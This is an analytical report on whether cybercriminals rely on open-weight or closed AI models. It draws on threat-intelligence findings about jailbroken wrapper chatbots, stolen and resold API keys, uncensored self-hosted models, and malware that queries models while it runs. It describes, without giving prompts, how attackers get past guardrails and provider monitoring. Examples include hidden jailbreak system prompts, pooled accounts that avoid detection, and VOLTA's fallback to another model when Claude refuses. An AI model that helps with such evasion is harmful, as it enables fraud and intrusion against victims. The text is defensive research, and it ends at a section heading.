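# Do cybercriminals rely on open or closed AI models? What the security industry reports

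## Open and closed models, and how investigators tell which one was used

Cybercriminals use large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly for programming, writing and research, as other people do. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, concluded this in 2025 after reviewing the features that sellers of criminal chatbots advertise. Criminals may use the models to write phishing emails, which trick readers into giving up passwords, or to program ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some attackers have also let a model carry out parts of a break-in. Security companies, AI developers and government cyber agencies publish such findings as threat intelligence, which is research on attackers drawn from incidents, malware samples, criminal forums, internet scans and account logs.

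Whether criminals use open or closed models affects what anyone can do about the abuse. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, only through its developer's service or a licensed host, and the developer can watch for abuse and shut out abusers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them.

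### What a criminal gains and loses

Closed models have been more capable than open ones, though the difference may be small for much criminal work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited an independent safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from late January 2026. The evaluators compared it with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models released one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cyber security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in. A criminal who wanted scripts and routine code would have lost little by choosing Kimi.

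Prices are harder to compare because there are several ways to pay. In its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos contrasts costly frontier systems with cheaper open-weight ones, and expects falling running costs to change the economics for both attackers and defenders. Users who self-host a model, meaning they run a downloaded copy on machines they control, pay for hardware instead of for each request. Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?* ranks models by forecast criminal use, and the model sizes it gives show how much hardware needs vary. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good personal computer has. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 has a trillion, and few criminals own machines that can run them.

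Criminals can also use even the most expensive closed models without paying, by stealing API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a hosted model and ties its requests to an account, so the account's owner is charged for whatever the thief does with it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's investigators found groups with links to China stealing such credentials on a large scale and using them to pay for the model they used to find more credentials.

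Open and closed models also differ in how users can get around their guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A criminal using a closed model needs a jailbreak, an input written to make the model answer anyway, and the developer can respond by strengthening the guardrails. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it until it stops refusing, or choose a version whose guardrails have already been removed. Even so, Cisco Talos found in 2025 that many criminals preferred to abuse legitimate models. Larger models without guardrails gave better results but needed more powerful hardware than most users had, and many sellers of purpose-built criminal chatbots were swindling their customers.

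The main advantage of self-hosting is privacy. A company that hosts a model can log requests, trace them to an account and close it, disrupting the work of a gang that relies on that account. No provider sees the requests to a self-hosted model. Self-hosting still does not guarantee anonymity, as Transmit Security acknowledges, because the servers, payments and network traffic around the model can leave evidence.

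### Who runs the model

The phrase "open or closed" combines the question of whether the public can download a model's weights with the question of who runs the model. Guardrails depend partly on whether the weights are public, while logging and the risk of being cut off depend on who runs the model.

A closed model is in practice always hosted, but the host need not be the developer. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a trap in which the security company left credentials in a public code repository to see who would use them. One thief explored the account and then tried to call a Claude 3 model in seven regions of a cloud provider. The first people in a position to notice such an attempt are the cloud provider and the owner of the account. (A closed model on a criminal's own machine would require the theft of the weights themselves.)

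Attackers can use open-weight models through a hosting company or run them privately. LameHug, malware that CrowdStrike attributes to the Russia-linked group Fancy Bear, sent its requests to the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. Such a host can log requests and refuse service, much as OpenAI can. Fancy Bear is a state-linked group, not a criminal gang, but anyone can use a hosted model this way. Attackers avoid the provider's oversight only if they download the weights and run the model privately.

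People can run DeepSeek themselves or use it through a service. CrowdStrike calls it a "self-hosted" model, but Transmit Security expects most criminals to use DeepSeek-V4 through a service. Even the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4 has 285 billion parameters. A report that a gang used DeepSeek therefore doesn't show whether a company could have seen the requests and stopped them.

News reports also cause confusion by using "open-source" for hacking tools as well as models. Artex, which appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026, is an agent framework, which is software that lets a model plan steps, run tools and act on the results. It doesn't include a model, and Greig reported that users can connect Claude or GPT as easily as DeepSeek or Kimi. Because Artex's public code doesn't show which model was used in a given attack, the FBI had to examine copies of Artex that attackers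 controlled. Chinese models were the most common in those copies, with DeepSeek's Flash family well ahead. The FBI attributed this to capability, low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails" when the user presented the work as penetration testing, the authorised testing of a system's defences.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the falling cost of attacks to such frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A reseller's customer uses a model hosted by someone else, which may be open-weight or closed.

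### What each kind of evidence misses

AI developers can identify the model most reliably, because they know which of their models answered a request and can often read the whole exchange. But each developer sees only the abuse of its own service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid this monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

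Criminal forums may give a broader view, and the most quoted figure on the subject comes from them. CrowdStrike counted mentions of AI models in forum discussions during 2025 and found that users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model. Taken literally, that means 6.5 mentions of ChatGPT for every mention of the runner-up. According to Cyber Daily, the runner-up was Gemini, with Grok, DeepSeek and Claude behind it. CrowdStrike classes all five except DeepSeek as commercially built and hosted. WormGPT, the best-known chatbot made for crime, came up far less often.

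CrowdStrike concludes that the figure primarily reflects ChatGPT's general popularity, so it is weak evidence that criminals prefer closed models. The discussions included "both non-criminal and criminal users". Some of them wrote "ChatGPT" to mean language models in general, and others named it only to compare it with something else. Mentions rose mainly when a company released a new version, when users had opinions about how well a model performed, or when a service went down. The largest jump for Grok followed its racist and antisemitic output.

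The data also has a bias that cleaning would not remove, because hosted models would probably attract more posts than self-hosted ones even if equal numbers of criminals used each. A downloaded model has no provider outages and changes only when its owner changes it, so its users have fewer reasons to post about it.

Descriptions of the figure outside the report dropped these qualifications. CrowdStrike's web page advertising the report shortened the source to "criminal forums", and Cyber Daily wrote of dark web hacking forums. Transmit Security took the finding as a sign that familiar hosted products remain the criminals' default because they are easy to access and need no infrastructure. A count of mentions is weak evidence for that explanation, though it may well be true.

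Malware analysis can provide firmer evidence than talk. When a program calls a model while it runs, its code often contains the model's name and the host's address, as LameHug's did. Most criminal use leaves no such information. If a gang asks a chatbot for a script and pastes the answer into a file, analysts have to infer which model wrote it from the style and mistakes. CrowdStrike linked two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, to WormGPT because they shared encryption flaws specific to its templates. It traced some of the ransomware group Punk Spider's scripts to Gemini and others only "likely" to DeepSeek. Even a name such as WormGPT may not identify the underlying model, since some criminal chatbots are wrappers, products that pass their users' requests to another company's model under a new name.

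Internet scans can detect open-weight models whose use doesn't appear in developers' logs. The largest published example is *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) with the scanning company Censys. The scans looked for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but many owners open it to the internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries.

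Most of these machines were seen only intermittently. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. Meta's Llama was the most common model family, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than Kimi or GLM. Nearly half of the machines advertised that their models could call tools, meaning they could run code or operate other software as well as produce text.

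SentinelLABS was concerned that criminals could hijack these machines and run models on them while the owner paid for the electricity, with no provider monitoring them. This use doesn't fit neatly into the cases above, because the model runs on someone else's server, as in hosted use, but the owner may not know that anyone else is using it.

*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters) reports that researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, which is about 2% of all the models observed. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts, roughly one in 870, with a standard set of instructions for switching guardrails off, and calls this a lower bound. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". The published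 figures show how owners had set up their machines but not what anyone asked of them, so they measure only the opportunity for misuse. Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure had increased by 63% in nine months, so that opportunity has probably grown since.

A scan also finds only systems that are exposed to the internet. A careful gang would put its model behind a firewall, so the count of 175,108 hosts would not include it. Scans for hacking tools have the same limit. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 hosts with exposed copies of Artex for Censys. The FBI cited Censys for a figure of over 1,600 and warned that the real total was likely significantly higher.

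Incident responders, the specialists companies call in after a break-in, see what attackers did, but only at their own clients and from the victim's end. The victim's network holds the attacker's commands, but the exchange with the model took place elsewhere. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an extortion operation, JadePuffer, which it judged to be AI-driven because the attack adapted to its own failures in real time. Transmit Security notes that Sysdig could not identify the model.

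A hypothetical example shows how such gaps can distort a tally of cases. If 100 gangs use AI, 50 might use closed models and 50 might run open-weight models on their own machines. Investigators detect 20% of the first group, whose requests pass through a developer's servers, and 2% of the second, so they report 10 cases with closed models and 1 with a self-hosted model. A reader who took the reports at face value would think that criminals prefer closed models by ten to one, when the gangs are evenly divided. But investigators would also report about 10 and 1 if 91 gangs used closed models, 9 hosted their own, and 11% of each group were detected. Telling the two scenarios apart requires the detection rates, which nobody knows because calculating them would require a count of the undetected gangs. Adding the results of internet scans doesn't correct the imbalance, because a search for Ollama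 finds open-weight models by design and would miss every user of Claude.

Most of the firms that supply this evidence have a commercial interest in it. CrowdStrike's report ends with a section on its own products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the closed models whose abuse they describe, so they have a reason to show that their monitoring works and less reason to discuss what it missed. A security vendor can profit from alarm about either kind of model, so the direction of the bias is not always obvious. Government agencies have no product to promote, but they do not always collect their own data. The FBI's figure for Artex and Lake's figure both come from the same company's scans.

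## Chatbots and model access sold to criminals

Criminals who can't jailbreak a model or run one themselves can pay someone else to do it. Sellers have offered criminal chatbots since 2023, usually by subscription, and most of those researchers have managed to examine ran on closed models. The best-known chatbot, however, started with an open model.

### WormGPT and its imitators

A programmer calling himself "Last" announced WormGPT on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June, according to *Cato CTRL Threat Research* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks. Customers paid €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation. In August the journalist Brian Krebs identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old from Portugal. Morais told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. GPT-J 6B is an open-weight model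 with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI developed in 2021. The evidence that WormGPT used it is the seller's own claim, which Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, still qualifies with "reportedly".

Morais said that WormGPT's advantage was its large dataset, and claimed to have trained the model further on material about malware. But he conceded that it didn't differ from other uncensored models, or even from a jailbroken ChatGPT. The sellers closed the service on the day Krebs published, and blamed the publicity.

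Morais put the number of paying customers at about 200. In *Malla*, an academic study of malicious services built on language models, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. Morais may have exaggerated the number of customers, or taken money elsewhere. The payments continued until 12 September, five weeks after WormGPT closed. The researchers also paid for WormGPT but never received access.

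FraudGPT, which appeared in July 2023, may never have worked. When Cisco Talos tried to buy access, the seller supplied a login that failed and then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for software that would get past the login page. Other buyers described the same trick. Sophos found forum users who suspected several imitators, including EvilGPT and DarkGPT, were also scams.

Some products suspected of being scams did work. In May 2024 the security company Trend Micro recognised WormGPT as the only genuine criminal model and listed FraudGPT, XXXGPT, WolfGPT, EvilGPT and DarkGPT as possible scams, according to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024). Lin and colleagues had obtained working copies of all of these except FraudGPT, though the products had no model of their own.

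Sellers have since reused the WormGPT name so often that it no longer identifies a single product. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho for Trend Micro, describes several Telegram channels and chatbots exploiting the name. One website claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a "next-generation" WormGPT, a figure the researchers doubted.

### How a wrapper works, and how researchers unmask one

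The buyer of a wrapper pays, usually in cryptocurrency, and gets a login to a website or access to a Telegram chatbot. When the buyer types a request, the seller's server adds a hidden system prompt (standing instructions for the model) that contains the jailbreak. The server sends both to a model provider using the seller's API key and displays the answer under the product's name.

The provider sees only the seller's account. Trend Micro's researchers told SecurityWeek that criminals were reluctant to use ChatGPT or Gemini directly because the companies could trace them, and that jailbreaking services addressed this concern. But the buyer has to trust the seller, who can read every request, and the provider can cut off all the seller's customers by closing one account.

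Lin and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to identify the hidden models. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023, found 14 services, and obtained samples of nine of them. Two of those, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts. They identified the models behind the other seven.

| Service | Price | Model | Open or closed | Main evidence |
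|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Closed | Network traffic |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Closed | Hosting page |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | Closed | Network traffic and comparison of answers |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | Closed | Source code |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | Closed | Source code |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | Closed | Its own chat page and comparison of answers |
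| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Open-weight | Its own description and comparison of answers |

To compare answers, the researchers put the same malicious requests to six candidate models and collected 15,114 responses. They used these to train a program, called a classifier, to identify which model had written a response. In tests, its precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that about 87% of its attributions to a model were correct and it identified about 87% of each model's responses. The classifier could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have mislabelled a service that used any other model. In all three cases, though, its result agreed with the other clues.

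Lin and colleagues also examined 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where users build chatbots on models the platform supplies. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of them, Claude models powered 16, and GPT-4 powered six. Only two used an open-weight model, Pygmalion-13B. Of the 205 free and paid products with an identified model, 202 used a closed one. The platforms' choice of models explains part of this result, so the seven paid services are better evidence of what sellers preferred. But FlowGPT offered Pygmalion, and only two of the 73 malicious chatbots there used it.

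Lin and colleagues sorted the models into "censored" and "uncensored", regardless of whether they were open or closed. The uncensored group included Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, closed models that OpenAI offered only through its own service, because these older models would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. The two Davinci models also wrote better malicious code and phishing material than Pygmalion or Luna, which gave sellers a practical reason to choose them.

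That choice left the sellers dependent on OpenAI. When the company retired the Davinci models for all customers in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. FreedomGPT, the service with a downloadable model, still worked in March, but so did XXXGPT, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

### Xanthorox

Xanthorox's seller claimed that the chatbot used custom-built models on his own servers, with no connection to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He announced it on Telegram in October 2024 and advertised it on criminal forums from February 2025, while insisting in public that it was for ethical hacking and research. A subscription cost $300 a month, and an advanced package cost $2,500 a year.

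Trend Micro's tests only partly supported this account. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo asked Xanthorox for several kinds of malicious code and received clear, working programs with instructions. The chatbot was much less useful for research because it couldn't reach the internet, although its menu had a switch for that, and had no information on fairly recent vulnerabilities.

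The researchers then asked the chatbot for its system prompt, which it gave them without resistance. Much of the prompt consisted of instructions to disregard guidelines and moral limits. As far as they could tell, the seller had also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen examples) for the same purpose and to give it a flirtatious personality. The jailbreak instructions were the most telling clue, because someone who controls a model and can retrain it, or who can download one without guardrails, has little need to keep jailbreaking it.

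When asked what model it was, the chatbot repeatedly answered Google's Gemini Pro. Sancho and colleagues also inferred the version from the chatbot's answer about how much text it could handle at once. Language models can give wrong answers about themselves, so both clues could be mistaken. The researchers also said the service might switch between several models.

Google had better evidence because it could check its own accounts. It told Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in violation of the company's rules. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini, rather than on a custom model. The seller had connected these products with open-source tools that handle the chat window and let a model operate other software. Google closed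 the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

Using Gemini also limited what the seller could offer. The terms of service banned phishing sites, and breaking the rule could mean losing the account. Sancho and colleagues suspected that the seller had left out internet access because Google might notice the traffic. The product could not provide the privacy that its advertisement promised.

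### Trend Micro's forecast and the evidence against it

Xanthorox was the main example in a report that Ciancaglini and Sancho published in January 2026. They concluded that criminals mostly jailbreak commercial models and that "jailbreak-as-a-service" dominates the market. They saw no models that criminals had built themselves and ran on their own infrastructure. They argued that this is because training a competitive model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise, while a jailbreak lets criminals exploit models that legitimate companies have already spent billions developing. They expected the market to "keep evolving within these existing constraints".

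The cost of training explains why criminals don't build models from scratch, but not why they wouldn't download an open-weight model, whose developer has already paid for the training. Ciancaglini and Sancho's explanation was that uncensored models that run locally exist, but none was as powerful as a fine-tuned Gemini. That part of their argument holds only while the gap lasts, and by July 2026 open-weight models were approaching the cyber capabilities of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

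Trend Micro's researchers had expected criminals to move to downloadable models. In 2024 they told SecurityWeek that criminals could choose from more than 6,700 language models on Hugging Face. "We are slowly moving into this era," they said, in which criminals might no longer need OpenAI. Twenty months later, the company's report described a market that had hardly moved in that direction. The two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, because downloading a model is different from building one, and Sancho and colleagues still thought criminals might someday use small local models for specialised tasks. But the researchers' emphasis had changed because of what they saw on sale.

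Some of what Ciancaglini and Sancho saw doesn't fit the division between open and closed models. They cite KawaiiGPT, a free wrapper that several security companies described in November 2025, as another product that relies on "commercial AI models". It sends its users' requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2. Gemini is closed, but DeepSeek and Kimi K2 have open weights. "Commercial" makes sense here if it means that a company sells access to the model. If so, the report's conclusion is about hosted use, and jailbreaking DeepSeek through a hosting company is as much evidence for it as jailbreaking Gemini. Readers who take "commercial" to mean "closed" will overestimate how much the market depends on American developers.

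Cato Networks found a similar mix in two later WormGPTs, both of which Simonovich accessed through Telegram. The chatbot that a seller called "keanu" advertised in February 2025 identified itself as Grok, and Simonovich concluded that it was a wrapper for the API of xAI, Grok's developer. After he extracted its system prompt, the seller replaced it with one meant to keep the instructions secret. The other chatbot, which "xzin0vich" had advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Its system prompt named Mixtral, and it disclosed technical settings that matched Mixtral's design. Simonovich was highly confident that the model was Mixtral but did not establish whether the seller ran it directly or paid a host to run it.

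CyberScoop, reporting Cato's findings, described such products as "usually cobbled together from open-source models and other toolsets", which is nearly the opposite of Trend Micro's view. CyberScoop gave no count to support "usually". Rapid7 (2026), a security company, agrees with Trend Micro that most sellers haven't built original models, but lists fine-tuned open-weight models among their products, alongside jailbreaks and wrappers.

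Criminals can also run uncensored models themselves instead of buying a finished chatbot. Cisco Talos reported that Ollama users can easily download such models, including a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its guardrails removed. WhiteRabbitNeo, which is advertised to security teams but also popular with criminals, readily writes hacking tools and phishing emails. Talos found these models hard to use well on ordinary hardware, but this matters less to someone who needs only a passable phishing email.

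In the first half of 2026, analysts at Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, saw individual criminals increasingly run automated tools locally with open-source AI and rely less on underground sellers. "Open-source AI" may include tools as well as models, so the observation doesn't show how many criminals hosted their own models. But any forecast based on what is for sale will miss criminals who successfully run their own model, because they have no reason to buy a chatbot.

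The products that researchers exposed later in 2026 mostly support Trend Micro's view. In July, Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) described a commercial attack tool that a Russian-speaking seller called Trim had built on jailbroken Claude models. In August, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported that the security company ThreatDown had traced the chatbot Kriminal to Grok. Kriminal operated on the open web, where anyone could find it through Google, and had a public page with five price levels.

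New sellers still claim that their products don't depend on such models. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that Sophos found a product called Luciferus on sale on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The Xanthorox case suggests that such advertisements are poor evidence of which model a product uses.

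Criminals also use closed models without any wrapper. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (August 2026), Biasini analysed prompt logs that Talos had collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers used ordinary AI products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. Because Biasini set out to study cloud-based AI, the logs can't show how often attackers preferred a local model, but they do confirm that some criminals accept the risk of using a service that can monitor them.

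### Stolen and resold access

Attackers can reduce that risk by using a stolen API key, because their requests then appear to come from the key's owner. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving black market in these keys. Thieves collect many of them from poorly secured AI software, including gateways that hold keys for many users. These gateways are popular in countries that block foreign AI services.

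Attacks on popular software can expose even more keys at once. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used programs, including LiteLLM, which connects other software to many model providers. Google warned that the attack could expose many AI keys.

Other attackers open their own accounts in bulk. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that automatically register premium accounts, pass anti-bot checks, and cancel before payment is due. Relay software then combines accounts from Gemini, Claude and OpenAI behind a single address. Google's detailed examples involve groups linked to China, but it found that both criminals and state-backed groups still use commercial models.

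Pooling accounts makes a reseller harder to detect and shut down. Suppose a reseller's customers send 1,000 requests a day through 50 accounts. Each account sends only 20, which looks like ordinary use, and each customer's questions are spread across many accounts. If the provider closes one account, the reseller loses 2% of its capacity and can replace the account. To stop the business, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together. Google recommends looking for signs of the relay software in network data.

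Resold access weakens two of the arguments for self-hosting. The criminal gets a strong model at little cost, without buying hardware, and the provider can't easily tell who is sending the requests. But the guardrails still apply, and the provider can still read the requests. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a hacktivist, a politically motivated attacker, who had used stolen API keys to sustain a campaign against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that such a campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

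## Malware that asks a model for code while it runs

Some malware carries a fixed prompt, sends it to a model after infecting a computer, and runs the code that comes back, without a criminal typing the requests. LameHug, which the Russia-linked group Fancy Bear used against Ukraine, was disguised as an image generator. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that while victims used it, the program prompted a Qwen model for one-line Windows commands to collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. LameHug ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

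Attackers hope that malware will be harder to detect if it asks a model for code while it runs. Ordinary malware carries its own commands, so antivirus companies can write a signature, a pattern that identifies every copy. Code written by a model during an attack may differ on each computer and match no signature. One version of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Gemini, contained instructions for Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. HONESTCUE obtains part of its code from Gemini and runs it in memory without saving it to disk. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that HONESTCUE's prompt would probably not look malicious out of context, which makes it hard for guardrails to catch.

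Attackers may also want malware that adapts to its surroundings. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* describes a design in which the malware sends a model a summary of the infected computer, and the model selects the next action or assesses whether the computer is worth more effort. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* describes LameHug as adapting in real time. But the prompts Google published were requests for commands to collect the same kinds of information from every computer, which a programmer could have written in advance.

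### The known families

By the end of October 2026, researchers had named at least ten families of malware that query a model while running. Some of the later ones ask the model for decisions or analysis instead of code. The groups that found these families include the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team (CERT-UA) and the security company ESET.

| Family | Model | Weights | Where the model runs | Finder and date | Used in attacks? |
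|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | Google | Google, June 2025 | No, a test |
| LameHug (PROMPTSTEAL) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Open | Hugging Face | CERT-UA, July 2025 | Yes |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss | Open | Victim's computer | ESET, August 2025 | No, a university prototype |
| MalTerminal | ChatGPT | Closed | OpenAI | SentinelLABS, September 2025 | Probably a test |
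| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Closed | Google | Google, September 2025 | Probably a test |
| QUIETVAULT | Gemini or Claude, according to Trend Micro | Closed | Reached through the victim's own AI tools | Google, reported November 2025 | Yes |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | Google | ESET, by May 2026 | Unclear |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Mixed | Commercial services | Cisco Talos, September 2026 | None confirmed |
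| NIK C2 | OpenAI model | Closed | OpenAI | Cisco Talos, October 2026 | Active server found |
| VOLTA | Claude Opus 4.6, then Kimi K2, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed | Reached through OpenRouter | Cisco Talos, October 2026 | Unclear |

Six malware families use only closed models, two use only open-weight models, and two use both. Google listed four of these families in 2025 but had seen only two of them in real attacks: LameHug, which used an open-weight model, and QUIETVAULT, which apparently used closed ones.

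QUIETVAULT is hard to classify as using open or closed models. According to Google, the program steals passwords and keys, and uses AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. Google didn't name the models, but Ciancaglini and Sancho, citing Google's report, wrote that QUIETVAULT queries Gemini or Claude. If the program uses whatever tools it finds, the model depends on what the victim installed, so the case is weak evidence of what criminals prefer.

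PromptLock is easier to classify. Its model, gpt-oss, came from OpenAI, a company best known for closed models, but the weights are public and the malware used them without OpenAI's service. ESET presented PromptLock as ransomware. Two days later, researchers at New York University published a paper on a prototype they had built. Ciancaglini and Sancho identify that prototype as PromptLock.

Six closed cases and two open ones are too few to establish that malware authors prefer closed models. If they chose each kind equally often, a random sample of eight would still include six or more closed cases about one time in seven. The sample also isn't random. Google found three of the six closed families, and two of those call Gemini, whose misuse Google is best placed to notice.

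*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes Cisco Talos software that searches data about suspicious files for the addresses of hosted models and, separately, for the names of programs that run models locally. Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA this way, and both use hosted models. Malware that contacts a model on the attacker's own server might contain neither clue.

*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, malware that steals passwords, payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets, then asks a model to rank the victim's assets by how much money they could bring. VOLTA sends the request to Claude first. If the reply contains phrases typical of a refusal, it tries the open-weight Kimi K2 and then Gemini. The malware's author apparently wanted Claude's analysis but expected its guardrails to block the request, and so chose an open-weight model as the first fallback.

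### Revoked keys and large downloads

Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that many criminals will adopt malware that generates code as it runs. A provider that discovers the abuse can revoke the API key, which disables the malware on every infected computer that uses that key. LameHug used an open-weight model but faced the same risk because Hugging Face hosted the model. Running the model on the victim's computer removes the need for a provider, but Ciancaglini and Sancho put the download for PromptLock's model at 11 GB per infection.

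The total matters less than the download on each computer, because the traffic would be spread across the victims' connections. At 100 megabits per second, 11 GB takes about 15 minutes, and Ciancaglini and Sancho think such a download would probably be noticed before long. The computer must also be powerful enough to run the model. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes a test on a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores, which the testers considered well above a standard laptop or desktop.

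Ciancaglini and Sancho also consider the technique unreliable. If an attacker tells 100 infected computers to ask a model for the same attack program, some may receive code that doesn't work and others code that behaves differently. An attacker can avoid this by writing and testing the program in advance.

Some newer malware is less vulnerable to key revocation. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that uses Gemini to decide where to tap on the screen, can receive new keys from the attackers' server while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that PROMPTSPY's developers had anticipated defenders' countermeasures. Ciancaglini and Sancho had considered replaceable keys, but thought that providers would examine the requests more closely and block them.

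CLOSEDQUORUM instead spreads its requests across several companies. It asks up to four providers to choose its next action and follows the most popular answer (Fetterman, *The Closed Quorum*, 2026). It can continue if one service fails, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), so revoking one key wouldn't be enough to stop it. However, the public version contained placeholder keys, and Talos never saw the whole system work. VOLTA's three models provide less protection because it reaches them all through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and could block access to all three.

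Keys don't last long once they become public, but attackers can easily replace them. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a search for AI keys in files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. The search found 647 keys, only three of which still worked. Fishbein suspects that providers scan the site for their own keys and revoke them. Most of the files were Android apps and many were old, so the result doesn't measure how long keys in malware last. Fishbein also found that many hosts offer free access to anyone with a disposable email address. He suggests that LameHug relied on such access, while Google thought it probably used stolen keys.

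Revoking a key also does less damage to malware that can work without a model. VOLTA has already stolen the victim's data by the time it contacts Claude, so revoking its key would stop only the analysis. NIK C2, a program for controlling infected computers, can steal passwords, record keystrokes and lock the screen. Raghuprasad (2026) reports in *NIK C2* that one command also lets the operator send any prompt to OpenAI through the victim's computer. Talos judged with moderate confidence that NIK C2 was more than a proof of concept.

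Ciancaglini and Sancho had anticipated something close to NIK C2. They thought the most practical design would be conventional malware with an optional AI command, with the attacker able to supply one-time keys for it. Malware could therefore use models more widely as an extra feature even if they are right to doubt malware that depends entirely on a model.

Smaller models would make downloads less of a problem for attackers. Splunk expects attackers to eventually deploy specially trained local models small enough to run quickly. A model with one billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about half a gigabyte, less than a twentieth of PromptLock's download. But a smaller model would probably make more coding mistakes, so the malware would be faster and harder to detect but less reliable.

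Malware doesn't need to download a model if the victim's computer already has a suitable one. The security company Dreadnode built a prototype that uses a model on the infected computer and needs no outside server to direct it. The newsletter Import AI (2025) took this as a sign that such malware was close, but stressed that it was still a prototype. QUIETVAULT, which uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, is less self-sufficient if those tools connect to a hosted model. To stop it, the provider would still have to tell the malware's requests apart from the victim's own, or cut off a legitimate customer.

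Trend Micro overlooks that an attacker could run one copy of an open-weight model on a server they control. Every infected computer could send its requests there without downloading a large model or relying on a key that a provider could revoke. Exposed machines like those SentinelLABS counted could serve the same purpose, and Fishbein rates them as the most durable source of free access. But defenders can block the server's address once they discover it, whereas requests to a well-known AI company may blend in with ordinary traffic.

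### How common such malware is

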